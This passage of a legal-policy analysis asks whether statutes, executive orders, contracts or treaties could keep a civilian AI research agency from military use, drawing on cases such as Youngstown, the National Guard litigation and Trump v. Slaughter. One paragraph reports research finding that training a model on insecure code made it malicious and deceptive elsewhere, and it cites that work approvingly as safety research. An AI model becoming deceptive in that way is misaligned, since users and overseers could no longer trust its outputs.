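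The law's scope would also be hard to define. The Atomic Energy Act names weapons and materials that a physicist can identify, but a training method that halves the compute a model needs is equally useful for a model that reads X-rays and one that plans cyberattacks. If Congress made all such methods secret, it would classify most of the field, including the civilian research that the example agency exists to do. If it covered only methods for dangerous models, researchers might not know they had created a secret until someone used their work. Congress could try a size limit, like the 10^26 operations in the 2023 reporting order, but researchers often develop a method on small models before anyone applies it to a large one.

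Even with a clear definition, secrecy would be difficult because many people already understand the subject. Mark and Scher concede that AI needs fewer rare materials than a bomb does, and that people can share research and even develop some AI on personal computers. The difficulty of obtaining plutonium or enriched uranium reinforced nuclear secrecy. An American law also would not stop researchers abroad from making and publishing the same discoveries. Zhang and Henderson doubt that restricting information is the right tool even for nuclear secrets if ordinary people can use AI to reconstruct them. They suggest paying more attention to later steps.

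Secrecy might also make AI less safe. Researchers outside the large laboratories find faults by studying how models learn. For example, Jan Betley and colleagues showed in 2025 that training a model to write insecure computer code could make it malicious and deceptive on unrelated subjects. Their paper helps developers avoid the fault, but it also describes a training method that makes a model dangerous, so publishing it might have been illegal under a broad born-secret rule.

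Congress could provide for this by giving qualified researchers permits, as it did in 1954. Permits would let cleared scientists check one another's work, but the foreign scientists in the example program would probably not get them, and neither would most students. The current administration's June 2026 order, by contrast, rules out mandatory licensing or preclearance of AI models, according to Lennett, though an executive order cannot stop Congress from requiring either.

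## Whether a statutory firewall can bind a future president

A president who wanted the example agency to build weapons might not need any of the powers described so far. The president could order the director to start. Clause 1 of the example charter forbids weapons work, so the director would face conflicting orders from the president and Congress. The leading case on that kind of conflict is Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer (1952), which concerned President Truman's seizure of steel mills.

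### The steel seizure case

In April 1952, during the Korean War, the steelworkers' union was about to strike. President Truman thought a stoppage would endanger American troops, and on April 8 he ordered Secretary of Commerce Charles Sawyer to seize most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. The companies sued. A district judge ruled against the seizure on April 29, but an appeals court suspended his order the next day, so the government kept the mills while the case went to the Supreme Court.

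On June 2, 1952, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against Truman in *Youngstown v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that the president's power to issue the seizure order had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and he found it in neither. Congress had considered a seizure power for labor disputes in 1947 and rejected it. Truman returned the mills, and the workers then struck for 53 days.

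The majority justices did not all agree with Black's reasoning. According to an encyclopedia entry, *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer 343 U.S. 579 (1952)*, only Black and William Douglas insisted on specific constitutional or statutory authority for a seizure. The opinion that courts now use most is Justice Robert Jackson's concurrence, which sorts presidential actions into three categories:

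1. Congress has authorized the action, expressly or by implication. The president's power is at its greatest.
2. Congress has neither authorized nor forbidden it. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight," where the outcome is uncertain.
3. The action contradicts what Congress has said or implied. The president's power is at its "lowest ebb," because the president can rely only on his own constitutional powers, minus any that Congress has over the subject.

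Jackson put the steel seizure in the third category. A president can still win a case in that category, but only by showing that the Constitution gives the power to the president alone. In *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), for example, the Supreme Court let the State Department ignore a statute on how passports describe Jerusalem, because only the president can recognize foreign governments.

### An order to begin weapons work

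An order to the example agency to design a weapon would fall into Jackson's third category, because clause 1 forbids it. Without the clause, the order would probably fall into the first category, because Congress would have created and funded a research agency and the president would be choosing among its possible projects, as the president can with the Genesis Mission.

Clause 1 may not cover work that is less obviously military, such as the model for planning fuel deliveries. The government could cite *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), in which the Supreme Court let the president suspend Americans' claims against Iran. No statute specifically authorized the suspension, but the Court upheld it partly because Congress had long accepted similar settlements. The agency would again have to rely on clause 3.

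The government can also look for a statute that authorizes the order. The dispute is then over which statute prevails. Courts first try to read the two statutes so that both have effect. If they can't, a specific law usually prevails over a general one and a newer law over an older one, though courts are reluctant to find that a new general law implicitly repealed an old specific one.

Under those rules, clause 1 would probably prevail over the Defense Production Act. The charter is newer than the 1950 act and deals with one agency by name, and the act's word "person" probably doesn't include a federal agency. Clause 1 would be less likely to prevail over a wartime law like the Overman Act, particularly if Congress wrote that the law applied "notwithstanding any other provision of law."

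The statutes may also not conflict. A rated order to the cloud company doesn't require the agency to break clause 3, so the president would be acting in Jackson's first category even though the agency would lose its chips.

### The commander-in-chief argument

Article II of the Constitution makes the president commander in chief of the armed forces. Some lawyers argue that a statute restricting military decisions is therefore invalid, at least in wartime. *On the Commander in Chief Power* (Luban 2008) describes how often the Bush administration made this argument after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The administration argued that the Constitution gives command to the president alone and that, as a practical matter, legislators and judges are badly placed to second-guess military decisions.

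For the example agency, the argument would be that a president facing an attack must be able to use every tool the government owns, including a model that Congress reserved for hospitals and universities. On this view, Congress can refuse to build the model but can't keep it from the commander in chief once it exists.

In *The Commander In Chief At The Lowest Ebb*, the fullest historical reply, Lederman and Barron (2008) found that Congress had long helped set the terms of battle and the conduct and composition of the armed forces, and that presidents had generally accepted these limits as legitimate until recently. An early example is *Little v. Barreme* (1804). Congress had allowed the navy to stop American ships sailing *to* French ports, but the president's instructions also covered ships coming *from* them. The Supreme Court made a captain who had followed the instructions pay damages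 for capturing a ship on its way from a French port.

Lederman and Barron accept that history doesn't settle the constitutional question. A president might obey a limit for political reasons without thinking it binding. The current Supreme Court is also wary of arguments from long practice. In its June 2026 ruling on removals, discussed below, it rejected what it called a "practice-makes-perfect theory of congressional power." But it rejected modern practice in that case because it thought the practice of the first Congress contradicted it. The limits on military action go back to the founding period, so they fit the Court's method better than independent agencies do.

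Even a justice who took a broad view of the president's power as commander in chief might uphold clause 1. The Constitution gives Congress the power to raise armies, make rules for them and decide what the government spends money on. A civilian research agency isn't part of the armed forces, and ordering its scientists to start a weapons program looks more like organizing wartime production than commanding troops. Truman needed steel for weapons too, but Jackson wrote that being commander in chief of the army and navy did not put a president in command of the country's industries.

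The president's argument is stronger when the model is finished and the emergency is already under way. If a foreign government were shutting down American power plants and the agency's model could find the fault in the plants' software, a court would be very reluctant to enforce clause 3 while the attack continued.

### Warrantless surveillance after 2001

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 was worded at least as strictly as the example charter. It required a special court's approval for wiretaps inside the United States in intelligence cases. It declared that it and the criminal wiretap law were the "exclusive means" of conducting electronic surveillance, and it made violations a crime. Congress also provided for war by letting the president conduct surveillance without court orders for the first 15 days after a declaration.

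In October 2001, President Bush secretly authorized the National Security Agency to intercept some international calls and emails of people in the United States without court orders. Justice Department lawyers first justified the program under the commander-in-chief power, and later added that Congress had implicitly allowed it by authorizing force against those responsible for the September 11 attacks. If Congress had allowed it, the program belonged in Jackson's first category rather than his third.

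The program ran for more than two years before anything seriously threatened it. In March 2004, the department's leaders refused to certify that part of it was lawful and prepared to resign, and Bush changed that part. The public learned of the program in December 2005 from the New York Times, which had held the story for about a year. A federal judge in Detroit ruled against the program in August 2006, but an appeals court threw the case out in July 2007 because the plaintiffs couldn't show that the agency had intercepted their own calls.

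By then the administration had placed the program under the special court's orders, in January 2007. Congress changed the law in 2008 to permit much of the surveillance and to protect telephone companies from lawsuits over their help. It restated the exclusive means clause in the same act. Prosecutors never charged an official over the program.

The clause therefore failed to stop the president for about five years. It had some effect inside the government, because lawyers reviewing the program in 2004 had to explain how the program complied with the statute and decided that part of it did not. If a president secretly ordered the example agency to do weapons work, its general counsel might be the first person to decide whether clause 1 prohibited it, long before any judge did.

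### Military money for the border wall

In the winter of 2018–19, President Trump asked Congress for $5.7 billion for a wall on the Mexican border. After a 35-day government shutdown, Congress gave him $1.375 billion for fencing. He signed the spending law on February 15, 2019, and declared a national emergency the same day.

President Trump's 2019 declaration of an emergency at the southern border allowed him to use section 2808 of Title 10, which lets the Pentagon carry out construction that Congress hasn't authorized if an emergency requires the armed forces and the projects are necessary to support them. In September the Pentagon put off 127 planned projects, such as repairs to bases, to free $3.6 billion for the wall. Both houses had already voted to end the emergency, but they couldn't override his veto.

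Two district judges ruled against this use of the money in late 2019, but neither ruling stopped it. An appeals court suspended the first judge's order in January 2020 and later held that the plaintiff, El Paso County in Texas, had no standing to sue. The second judge, in California, suspended his own order while the government appealed. The appeals court there agreed with him in October 2020 that the wall was not necessary to support the troops, but the government kept building until President Biden halted work on January 20, 2021.

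Trump claimed that one statute gave him the money that another had withheld. He did not claim a right to defy Congress, as Bush's lawyers had. He had room for this argument because Congress had refused the funds without barring the use of other money for the wall. Clause 1 leaves less room because it is an outright ban. Still, a president who can cite a plausible statute may be able to prolong such a dispute until the end of the term.

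### The National Guard cases

Courts held a president to a statute in the litigation over the National Guard, the part-time state forces that a president can sometimes call into federal service. The law at issue, 10 U.S.C. 12406, allows a president to call them up in an invasion, in a rebellion, or when the president is "unable with the regular forces to execute the laws."

In June 2025, President Trump took control of 4,000 California National Guard members in response to Los Angeles protests against immigration enforcement. Within days a district judge ruled against him, but an appeals court suspended the ruling. Reason's *Ninth Circuit* (2025) quotes the appeals judges as saying their review had to be "highly deferential." The troops were still under federal control in December, when the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Renewed Motion for Preliminary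 Injunction* (2025) said the administration wanted a blank check.

The result in Illinois was different because the first ruling stayed in effect. Trump called up 300 Illinois Guard members on October 4, 2025, and sent Texas Guard members to Chicago the next day. A judge blocked the deployment on October 9. On December 23 the Supreme Court, in *Trump v. Illinois* (2025), refused to lift the block. It read "regular forces" to mean the regular military, so before calling up the Guard, the president needed legal authority to enforce the law with the military and had to be unable to do so with those forces. The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 forbids using the military to execute the laws unless the Constitution or an act of Congress expressly allows it, and the government had not pointed to such authority in Illinois. Law Dork, a legal news site, traces this reading to a brief by Lederman, who co-wrote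 the study of the commander-in-chief power.

The administration then gave up control of the California troops on December 31, according to Bloomberg Government's *National Guard Troops in LA to Return to Newsom's Control* (2025). On October 23, 2026, the same three appeals judges who had sided with Trump in June 2025 ruled 2–1 against him. The majority held that his claim of a rebellion "did not reflect a colorable assessment within a range of honest judgment," as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *9th Circuit blocks path for Trump to again deploy national guard* (2026). In *Ninth Circuit Rules Trump Illegally Federalized National Guard in Los Angeles*, Somin (2026) notes that the ruling had little immediate effect because the deployment was long over. He still values it for treating such decisions as reviewable and giving the president only limited deference.

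The Posse Comitatus Act resembles a statutory firewall because it forbids a use of the government's own forces. The Supreme Court took the ban seriously even though the president said federal officers were in danger. The Court's tariff ruling two months later also held the president to the text of an emergency statute.

The Illinois ruling was only a preliminary order, however, and the Court left open whether judges can review a president's factual findings under the statute. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who agreed only with the result, noted that the ruling did not address the Insurrection Act or the president's claimed power to protect federal property with regular troops. He thought presidents might now use the regular military more. Similarly, a president who lost a case over clause 1 could instead use the Defense Production Act on the private laboratory.

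### The director's protection from removal

The president could also try to replace the director with someone more compliant. Clause 4 allows this only for cause, but the Supreme Court has now made that protection almost ineffective.

In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court let Congress protect members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) from dismissal over policy disagreements. It reasoned that the commission's work was mostly like that of a court or legislature and so involved no executive power. Many later agencies relied on that ruling. But in 2020 and 2021, the Court struck down the same protection for two agencies that each had a single director, as in the example charter.

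In 2025, President Trump began dismissing members of multimember commissions as well. In *Trump v. Wilcox*, the Court issued a temporary order in May 2025 that let the dismissal of a National Labor Relations Board member stand while the lawsuit continued. It reasoned that the government was likely to show that the board had considerable executive power.

The Supreme Court settled the question in June 2026 in *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case brought by Rebecca Slaughter, an FTC commissioner whom Trump had dismissed for not fitting his priorities. The Court ruled 6–3 that the president must be able to dismiss at will those who exercise executive power on the president's behalf, and it overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to one person, who can't answer to voters for subordinates he can't dismiss.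 Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied in dissent that the Constitution's text never mentions removal and that Congress had been creating independent agencies since 1887.

Some exceptions survive. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the Court kept the removal protection for governors of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, because of the bank's distinct history. Bomboy calls that ruling narrow and says it faulted the administration for not letting the governor argue her case (*Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, 2026). The Court also left open the position of judges on specialized courts such as the Tax Court. Nor did the Court settle the rules for "inferior officers", who work under the supervision of someone such as a department head, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*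 (2026).

The example agency's best argument would be that it has no executive power. The Court found that power in the FTC's issuing regulations, seeking penalties and suing companies, and a research agency does none of these things. Roberts acknowledged that not every office Congress creates comes with executive power, but his examples were bodies such as Georgetown University and the Boy Scouts, which are not really part of the government. The example agency spends public money and awards federal contracts under an act of Congress, and the government would argue that this is executing the law. The question the Court left open about inferior officers would not help either, because the director runs the agency and answers to no department head. A court would very probably let the president dismiss the director at will.

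*Slaughter* doesn't affect the nonprofit variant, whose director is a private employee.

Losing clause 4 would not by itself undo the other clauses. The Court noted that in earlier cases it had removed only the invalid protection and left the rest of the statute intact. So the replacement director would have the same legal duty to refuse weapons work. But the president could choose someone who read "weapons work" narrowly, and might be able to install an acting director without Senate confirmation. The Senate could still refuse to confirm a permanent director.

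### Who could sue

If the new director accepts the order, someone has to challenge it in court. A federal court will hear the case only if that person has standing, which means a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that the court can remedy. A general objection that the government is breaking the law isn't enough.

California and Illinois met this test easily in the Guard cases because the president had taken control of forces that their governors normally command. No one is so obviously placed to sue over an AI agency, and several of the likely plaintiffs would have difficulty meeting the test.

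- *The agency* can't realistically sue the president. The Justice Department handles most federal litigation and answers to the president.
- *The dismissed director* could challenge the dismissal, but after *Slaughter* would probably lose.
- *Members of Congress* usually can't sue as individuals when the executive ignores a law they voted for, under *Raines v. Byrd* (1997). A whole house might do better. In 2020 an appeals court let the House of Representatives sue over the border-wall money, but that decision was later wiped from the books when the case became moot.
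- *Taxpayers* almost never have standing to object to how the government spends money.
- *The agency's scientists* have some protection. A federal employee can refuse an order that would require breaking a law, and a supervisor may not punish the refusal. But the employee normally has to start with an administrative complaint, which can take years and concerns the punishment, not the weapons program.

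The best plaintiff would be a civilian user who lost something definite. If a hospital had 5,000 chips reserved for cancer research and the agency gave them to a weapons project, the hospital could show an injury and ask for the chips back. A state might sue if its public university lost computing time, because in *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023) the Supreme Court accepted a financial loss to a state-created loan company as an injury to Missouri.

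Even plaintiffs with standing may also need a law that lets them bring the claim. In July 2019, the Supreme Court allowed the Pentagon to spend $2.5 billion from other funds on the border wall while a lawsuit continued, because the environmental groups suing probably had no right to enforce the spending law. The government would make the same argument against a hospital suing under clause 3. The hospital could answer that Congress wrote the clause for civilian users. An express right to sue in the charter would settle the question.

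### Secrecy and deference

The hospital has to know what happened before it can complain. The president could classify the weapons project, and the hospital would then see only that its jobs were taking longer. The appeals court dismissed the Detroit surveillance case for a similar reason, and the Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013). Lawyers and journalists who often spoke with people abroad had challenged the 2008 surveillance law, and the Court held 5–4 that they lacked standing because they could only speculate that the government would intercept their communications.

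Copying the weights would be even harder to detect, because it wouldn't slow anyone's computing jobs. Even if the hospital learned of the copy, it would have no injury unless its own data or rights were involved.

Judges also tend to defer to the president on national security, but how much this matters depends on the wording of the statute. The Guard law applies if the president is "unable" to enforce the law, which leaves room for the president's own judgment. Even Kavanaugh, who voted against the deployment, thought the president would have great discretion over that question. Clause 1 contains no such condition, so a judge would have to decide only what counts as weapons work. That is an ordinary question of interpretation, though the government could still argue that the Pentagon knows better than a court whether a given model is a weapon.

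### How long courts take, and how long copying takes

The five episodes took very different amounts of time.

| Episode | First court order against the president | What ended the action |
|---|---|---|
| Steel mills, 1952 | After 21 days | Supreme Court ruling, after 55 days |
| Surveillance without court orders, 2001 | After nearly 5 years | The administration moved the program under court orders, after about 5 years and 3 months |
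| Military construction money for the wall, 2019 | After about 10 months | A new president, after 23 months |
| National Guard in Los Angeles, 2025 | After 5 days | The administration returned control, after nearly 7 months |
| National Guard in Chicago, 2025 | After 5 days | The first order, which higher courts left in force |

The higher courts' response mattered more than the first judge's speed. In both Guard cases a judge acted within five days, but in California the president kept control because an appeals court suspended the order. In the Illinois case, the Justice Department asked the Supreme Court for "immediate" relief and waited more than two months for an answer, during which the deployment stayed blocked.

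A firewall works reasonably well for compute when a court takes 55 days to rule. If the hospital won, it would have lost 55 days of research, but the agency could then give the chips back.

Model weights, by contrast, can be moved quickly. If the agency's model had a trillion parameters, each stored in two bytes, the file would be two terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. A connection that carries 10 billion bits per second would transfer it in 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes. Encryption and security checks might stretch that to a day, which would still be too fast for even the judges in the Guard cases to stop the transfer.

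A court could order the Pentagon to delete its copy of the model and stop using it, but the judge would mostly have to take the Pentagon's word that no copy remained. When Truman's officials had to hand back the steel mills, everyone could see whether they had done so. By the time of the order, engineers might have retrained the model or used it to train another one, and it's unclear whether an order to delete the original would cover the resulting models. The plaintiff's only good chance would be to learn of the transfer beforehand and get a temporary order stopping it.

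### A charter made only by executive order

This analysis assumes that Congress wrote the charter. If a president created the agency by executive order, Jackson's third category would not apply, because a later president who ordered weapons work would contradict only that order, which any successor can revoke.

The order doesn't firmly bind the president who signs it either. In December 2007, Senator Sheldon Whitehouse made public several conclusions from secret Justice Department opinions about surveillance. One was that a president who departs from an executive order has "modified or waived it" rather than violated it, and doesn't need to issue a new order. On that view, the president could privately waive the order's promise of no weapons work and leave the public text unchanged.

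While the order remains in force, it gives lower-level officials a reason to refuse a request from a general or a cabinet secretary. A regulation issued under a statute would be somewhat stronger, because an agency usually has to publish a proposed repeal and take comments before it can repeal the regulation. That would delay a president by some months.

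## Whether a statutory firewall can bind a future Congress

Congress can repeal even a statutory charter by an ordinary vote. Suppose the Congress that creates the example agency tries to prevent this by adding a sentence to clause 1: "This ban is permanent, and no later Congress may repeal it." Lawyers call this entrenchment, an attempt by one legislature to stop a later one from changing its law by the ordinary procedure. A court would almost certainly give the sentence no effect.

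### The rule against binding later legislatures

William Blackstone, the English jurist whose commentaries trained many early American lawyers, wrote in 1765 that acts of Parliament limiting the power of later Parliaments "bind not." Chief Justice John Marshall adopted the principle in *Fletcher v. Peck* (1810). The case arose after Georgia's legislature sold a vast tract of land to companies that had bribed its members. The next legislature annulled the sale and, according to the Federal Judicial Center, had the original law publicly burned.

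Marshall agreed that, in general legislation, one legislature "cannot abridge the powers of a succeeding legislature." But he made an exception for things already done under a law. Georgia could repeal its policy of selling land, but it could not take back land that innocent buyers now owned. Similarly, if the agency had sold old chips to a university, a later Congress could not simply cancel the sale. The exception doesn't cover Clauses 1 and 3, because they govern what the agency does in future.

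Congress cannot bind a later Congress by declaring a statute's terms perpetual. In 1890 Congress created Rock Creek Park in Washington, D.C., on land "perpetually dedicated" to public enjoyment, and charged nearby landowners for the benefit to their property. A later Congress ordered a fire engine house built in the park. The neighbors sued, arguing that they had paid for a permanent park. In *Reichelderfer v. Quinn* (1932), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against them, holding that the dedication expressed only the will of a particular Congress and that the neighbors had no property right in having the policy continue.

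A hospital that built its cancer research around the agency's civilian compute would be in the same position as the neighbors. If Congress repealed clause 3, the hospital's reliance on that clause would not by itself entitle it to anything.

### Clauses that demand an express repeal

A more modest clause might provide that no later law overrides the charter unless it cites the charter by name. Congress has put similar clauses into many statutes, including the National Emergencies Act. Congress can still repeal these statutes by majority vote, and the clauses only specify the wording to use.

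The Supreme Court considered a similar requirement in *Dorsey v. United States* (2012). An 1871 law keeps a repealed criminal penalty in force for crimes committed before the repeal unless the repealing act "shall so expressly provide." In 2010 Congress reduced the mandatory minimum sentences for many crack cocaine offenses without any express provision for earlier crimes. After the change, a judge sentenced Corey Hill to the old ten-year minimum for selling 53 grams in 2007. The new minimum was five years. The Court held that the lower minimum applied, reasoning that Congress could exempt the 2010 act from the 1871 requirement "expressly or by implication as it chooses." The four dissenters disagreed about which minimum applied but agreed that Congress need not make an express statement.

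In *Lockhart v. United States* (2005), the government was withholding a man's Social Security payments to collect old student loans. The Social Security Act protected those payments from any later law that did not expressly refer to the protection. The Court found such a reference in a 1996 law and left open whether one was necessary. Justice Antonin Scalia argued in a concurring opinion that it was not. A clause requiring an express reference, or "magical password" as he called it, is itself only a statute, so a later Congress can override it like any other statute, including by passing a law that plainly contradicts it.

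Such a clause can still affect how a court reads an unclear law. *Dorsey* treated the 1871 act as a background principle that Congress knows about when it legislates, so judges should look for a clear sign that Congress meant to depart from it. Scalia doubted that this added much, because courts already presume that Congress does not repeal laws by implication.

### The case for letting Congress entrench a law

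*Legislative Entrenchment* (2002), by the law professors Posner and Vermeule, argues that the courts should abandon the rule. Congress could then, for example, require a two-thirds vote of each house to repeal clause 1. That requirement would also have to apply to its own repeal, because otherwise a simple majority could repeal it first and then repeal clause 1.

Some legal scholars have found nothing in the Constitution that forbids Congress from binding later Congresses, a practice called entrenchment. Article I lists several things Congress may not do, such as punish people for acts that were legal at the time, but entrenchment isn't among them. These scholars also argue that every law burdens later legislators. A legislature can ban bicycles from a park and require a two-thirds vote to lift the ban, or it can replace the smooth paths with gravel. Both make it harder for a later majority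 to bring bicycles back, yet no one considers laying gravel unconstitutional. Entrenchment could also make a government's promises more credible. Foreign scientists might be more willing to join a civilian AI agency if they knew that the next Congress couldn't turn it over to the military.

In *Symmetric Entrenchment*, Rappaport and McGinnis (2003) replied, citing early comments by James Madison, that the framers adopted the traditional English and American rule against entrenchment. They also objected that entrenchment would let Congress pass what amount to constitutional amendments by majority vote. Posner and Vermeule had anticipated this objection, pointing out that an entrenched statute, unlike an amendment, could not give the government new constitutional powers or take away constitutional rights.

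That answer is correct, but the problem remains. An entrenched statute would restrain later majorities on its subject much as a constitutional amendment does, even though a bare majority could have passed it. A Congress that favored military AI could use the same device to require the agency to serve the Pentagon, and a later bare majority that disagreed couldn't repeal the requirement. Rappaport and McGinnis therefore thought entrenchment generally desirable only when a law needs the same supermajority to pass as to repeal, though they still considered entrenchment by statute unconstitutional.

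Posner and Vermeule show that the constitutional text is less clear than judges assume, and that it is hard to distinguish a law that is hard to repeal from one that is costly to undo. They don't show that a court would enforce a two-thirds clause. They take no position on whether courts should, and they acknowledge that the Supreme Court treats the rule against entrenchment as an axiom. Anyone drafting a charter has to assume that a simple majority can undo it, subject to the president's veto.

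### How a firewall can fall without an open repeal

Congress could assign the agency military work without repealing clause 1, by passing a later law on a specific subject. If a defense act required the agency to write targeting software for Army drones, it would unavoidably conflict with clause 1. A court would follow the newer law for that project and leave the ban in place for everything else.

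Congress can make its intention clearer with the phrase "notwithstanding any other provision of law." The 1996 law in *Lockhart* used that phrase and also named the Social Security provision it was overriding, which was enough to override it. The government didn't argue that the general phrase would have been enough alone, so the Court didn't decide that question. After *Dorsey*, whether the phrase alone would override the example charter would probably depend on how plainly the rest of the new law contradicted the charter.

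Congress could also stop funding the agency without changing its charter. Without an appropriation, the agency couldn't pay the cloud company or the private laboratory, and both could sell their services to the Pentagon. Even if the charter promised ten years of funding, a later Congress could refuse to appropriate the money.

A rider, a provision attached to a larger bill, is harder for a civilian program's supporters to fight. Congress must pass spending laws every year to keep the government open, so members who dislike one provision may vote for the bill anyway. Courts are especially reluctant to find that a spending law has repealed another law by implication. In *TVA v. Hill* (1978), the Supreme Court stopped a nearly finished dam in Tennessee because it threatened an endangered fish, even though Congress had kept funding its construction. But in 1979 Congress used a rider on a spending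 bill to order the dam's completion notwithstanding the Endangered Species Act.

A rider's effect is less predictable when Congress is less explicit. In 2009 Congress required any new law that exempts records from the Freedom of Information Act to cite the relevant part of that act. It then kept renewing an older rider restricting the release of federal gun-tracing data, without adding the citation. In December 2020 two federal appeals courts disagreed about whether the rider created an exemption, as Notice & Comment's *Dead-Hand Control and "Magical Passwords"* explains. The Ninth Circuit held that it did not, because it lacked the citation. The Second Circuit held that it did, relying heavily on the fact that Congress was reenacting a restriction older than the citation rule.

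Judge Patrick Bumatay, dissenting in the Ninth Circuit, argued that the citation rule was void because Congress can't add to the lawmaking steps the Supreme Court enforced in *INS v. Chadha*. Notice & Comment answers that naming an older law takes little effort and makes members notice what they are changing. That seems a good defense of such clauses as drafting rules, but under *Dorsey* a clear later law still prevails without the citation.

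### A one-line rider for a military command

Suppose a spending law for fiscal 2028 contains this line: "The agency shall support United States Cyber Command." The command conducts the military's operations in computer networks, including attacks. The line doesn't mention the charter.

A court would first ask whether the agency can obey both laws. Clause 1 bans weapons work, but it would survive because the agency could support the command in other ways, such as showing the command's staff how to find flaws in their own payroll system. Clause 3 is harder to reconcile with the rider because the command is not a civilian user. But the agency could still give training and advice without letting the command use its compute or models. Courts disfavor implied repeals, especially in spending laws, so a judge would probably choose this narrow reading and leave the whole charter intact. A clause requiring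 an express citation would support the same reading.

If a later law said, "The agency shall give United States Cyber Command access to its models," the agency could not comply with both that law and clause 3 of its charter under any reading. The later law would prevail, even without the words "repeal" or "notwithstanding." Clause 3 would still apply to other military users. Clause 1 would still stop the agency from building weapons itself, but it would not stop the command from using the models to plan an attack, because the charter binds only the agency.

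The rider would also strengthen the president's legal position. Without it, an order to open the models to the command would fall into Justice Jackson's third category, which covers presidential actions that contradict a statute. Under the second version, the president would be carrying out an act of Congress. Even the first version would give a willing director an excuse to hand over the models, and opponents would then have to find a plaintiff and sue.

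Riders in annual spending laws normally last one fiscal year unless Congress clearly makes them permanent. The command would lose its right of access in October 2028 if Congress didn't renew the rider, but it could keep what it had learned and perhaps any weights it had copied.

### Contracts that make the government pay

Congress can't stop a later Congress from repealing a law, but the government can make promises that cost money to break. The leading case is *United States v. Winstar* (1996). During the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, federal regulators persuaded healthy savings banks to take over failing ones. In return, the regulators let the buyers count an accounting asset called goodwill toward the capital they had to hold. In 1989 Congress banned most of this treatment, and many banks no longer met the capital requirements. The Supreme Court ruled 7–2 that the government had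 broken its contracts and owed damages.

The ruling did not restore the old accounting treatment. Justice David Souter's lead opinion read the agreements as promises to cover the banks' losses if the rules changed, which left Congress free to regulate. The Court of Federal Claims, which hears most large contract claims against the United States, awards money and generally cannot order the government to carry out a contract.

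Suppose a hospital has a contract with the example agency for 5,000 chips for a year, and Congress gives the chips to the military. If equivalent chips rent for $2 an hour each, replacing them would cost 5,000 × 8,760 hours × $2, or $87.6 million. The hospital might recover that sum after years of litigation, but the military would still have the chips. That cost might discourage a committee from moving chips for convenience, but it would hardly matter to a Congress that thought the country was in danger.

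The government might also avoid paying under the sovereign acts defense, which protects it from liability when a public and general law incidentally prevents it from keeping a contract. In *Horowitz v. United States* (1925), a buyer of government silk lost money because a federal railroad embargo delayed the shipment, and the Supreme Court denied his claim. The defense failed in *Winstar*, where Souter thought the 1989 law was aimed too directly at the government's own promises. The defense would probably be stronger for a wartime law giving defense users priority at every data center in the country than for a rider that took only this hospital's chips.

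The cloud company's contract offers less protection. Federal purchasing contracts usually let the government cancel for its own convenience. The supplier then recovers its costs and some profit on completed work, but not the profit it expected from the rest.

### Treaties and constitutional amendments

The United States could promise other countries in a treaty that the agency would stay civilian, but American courts give treaties and federal statutes equal rank, and the later one prevails if they conflict. Chae Chan Ping, a Chinese laborer living in California, left for a visit to China in 1887 with a certificate entitling him to return. Congress canceled such certificates while he was on his way back, and in 1889 the Supreme Court upheld the law even though it conflicted with treaties with China. Posner and Vermeule describe a stricter promise in a treaty with a Native American tribe, which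 required the consent of three quarters of the adult men living on the land. Congress broke that promise too, and the Court refused to intervene in *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903).

Courts try to read unclear statutes in ways that don't violate treaties, so a treaty would give the agency another argument against the vague version of the Cyber Command rider. If Congress clearly overrode the treaty, the United States would still be in breach of it, and its partners could withdraw their scientists and money. Those consequences may deter Congress more than anything a court could do.

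A treaty also has a weakness that a statute lacks, because presidents have withdrawn from treaties without a vote of Congress. President Carter ended a defense treaty with Taiwan this way, and in *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979) the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge by members of Congress without deciding whether he had the power to do so. In 2019 President Trump withdrew from a treaty with Russia on intermediate-range missiles after six months' notice. Congress passed a law in 2023 that forbids a president to leave NATO without an act of Congress or the approval of two thirds of the Senate, but no court appears to have tested it. If a president withdrew from an AI treaty, the statutory charter would remain in force.

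Only a constitutional amendment would legally prevent Congress from changing the ban on weapons work. Two thirds of each house can propose one, or two thirds of the state legislatures can call a convention to do so. Three quarters of the states, now 38 of 50, must then ratify it. That many states are very unlikely to amend the Constitution for one research agency, and the most recent amendment took effect in 1992. A later amendment could also repeal it, as the 1933 amendment repealed the 1919 ban on alcohol.

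### What keeps a repealable law alive

Rock Creek Park still exists, although Congress has been free to build on the rest of the land since the neighbors lost in 1932. The D.C. Council's current code still lets the National Park Service accept more land for the park. Millions of people have used the park and an agency looks after it, so any member of Congress who proposed to pave it would face organized opposition.

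Levinson and Sachs (2015) distinguish this kind of functional entrenchment from formal entrenchment, which depends on legal rules. According to *Superstatutory Entrenchment* (2011), the law professor William Eskridge and the political scientist John Ferejohn developed a related theory of "superstatutes," laws that grow out of successful social movements and gain strength from the agencies built to carry them out.

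Congress can quickly undo a promise that benefits only a few people. In June 1873, the local legislature of the District of Columbia exempted certain manufacturing property from general taxes for ten years. A year later, Congress taxed all real estate in the District except government property and property used for education or charity. A manufacturer argued that he was still exempt because the ten years weren't over. In *Welch v. Cook*, the Supreme Court held that the exemption carried "no pledge" against repeal and that the new tax had displaced it. The District needed revenue, and the exemption had only had a year to gain defenders.

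The example agency would be safer once hospitals, universities and state governments depended on it. Ending debate in the Senate normally takes 60 votes, so 41 determined senators could then block a repeal bill, although they would find it harder to hold up a whole spending bill over one rider. But the institutions that depend on the agency may care more about its budget than about its ban on military work. If the Pentagon offered to double the agency's compute in exchange for access, some of them might ask Congress to accept.

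## Charter clauses that would limit these powers

A program needs years to gain defenders, but Congress could write limits on the emergency powers into the example charter from the start. The Defense Production Act already contains such a limit.

### The chemical and biological weapons limit in the DPA

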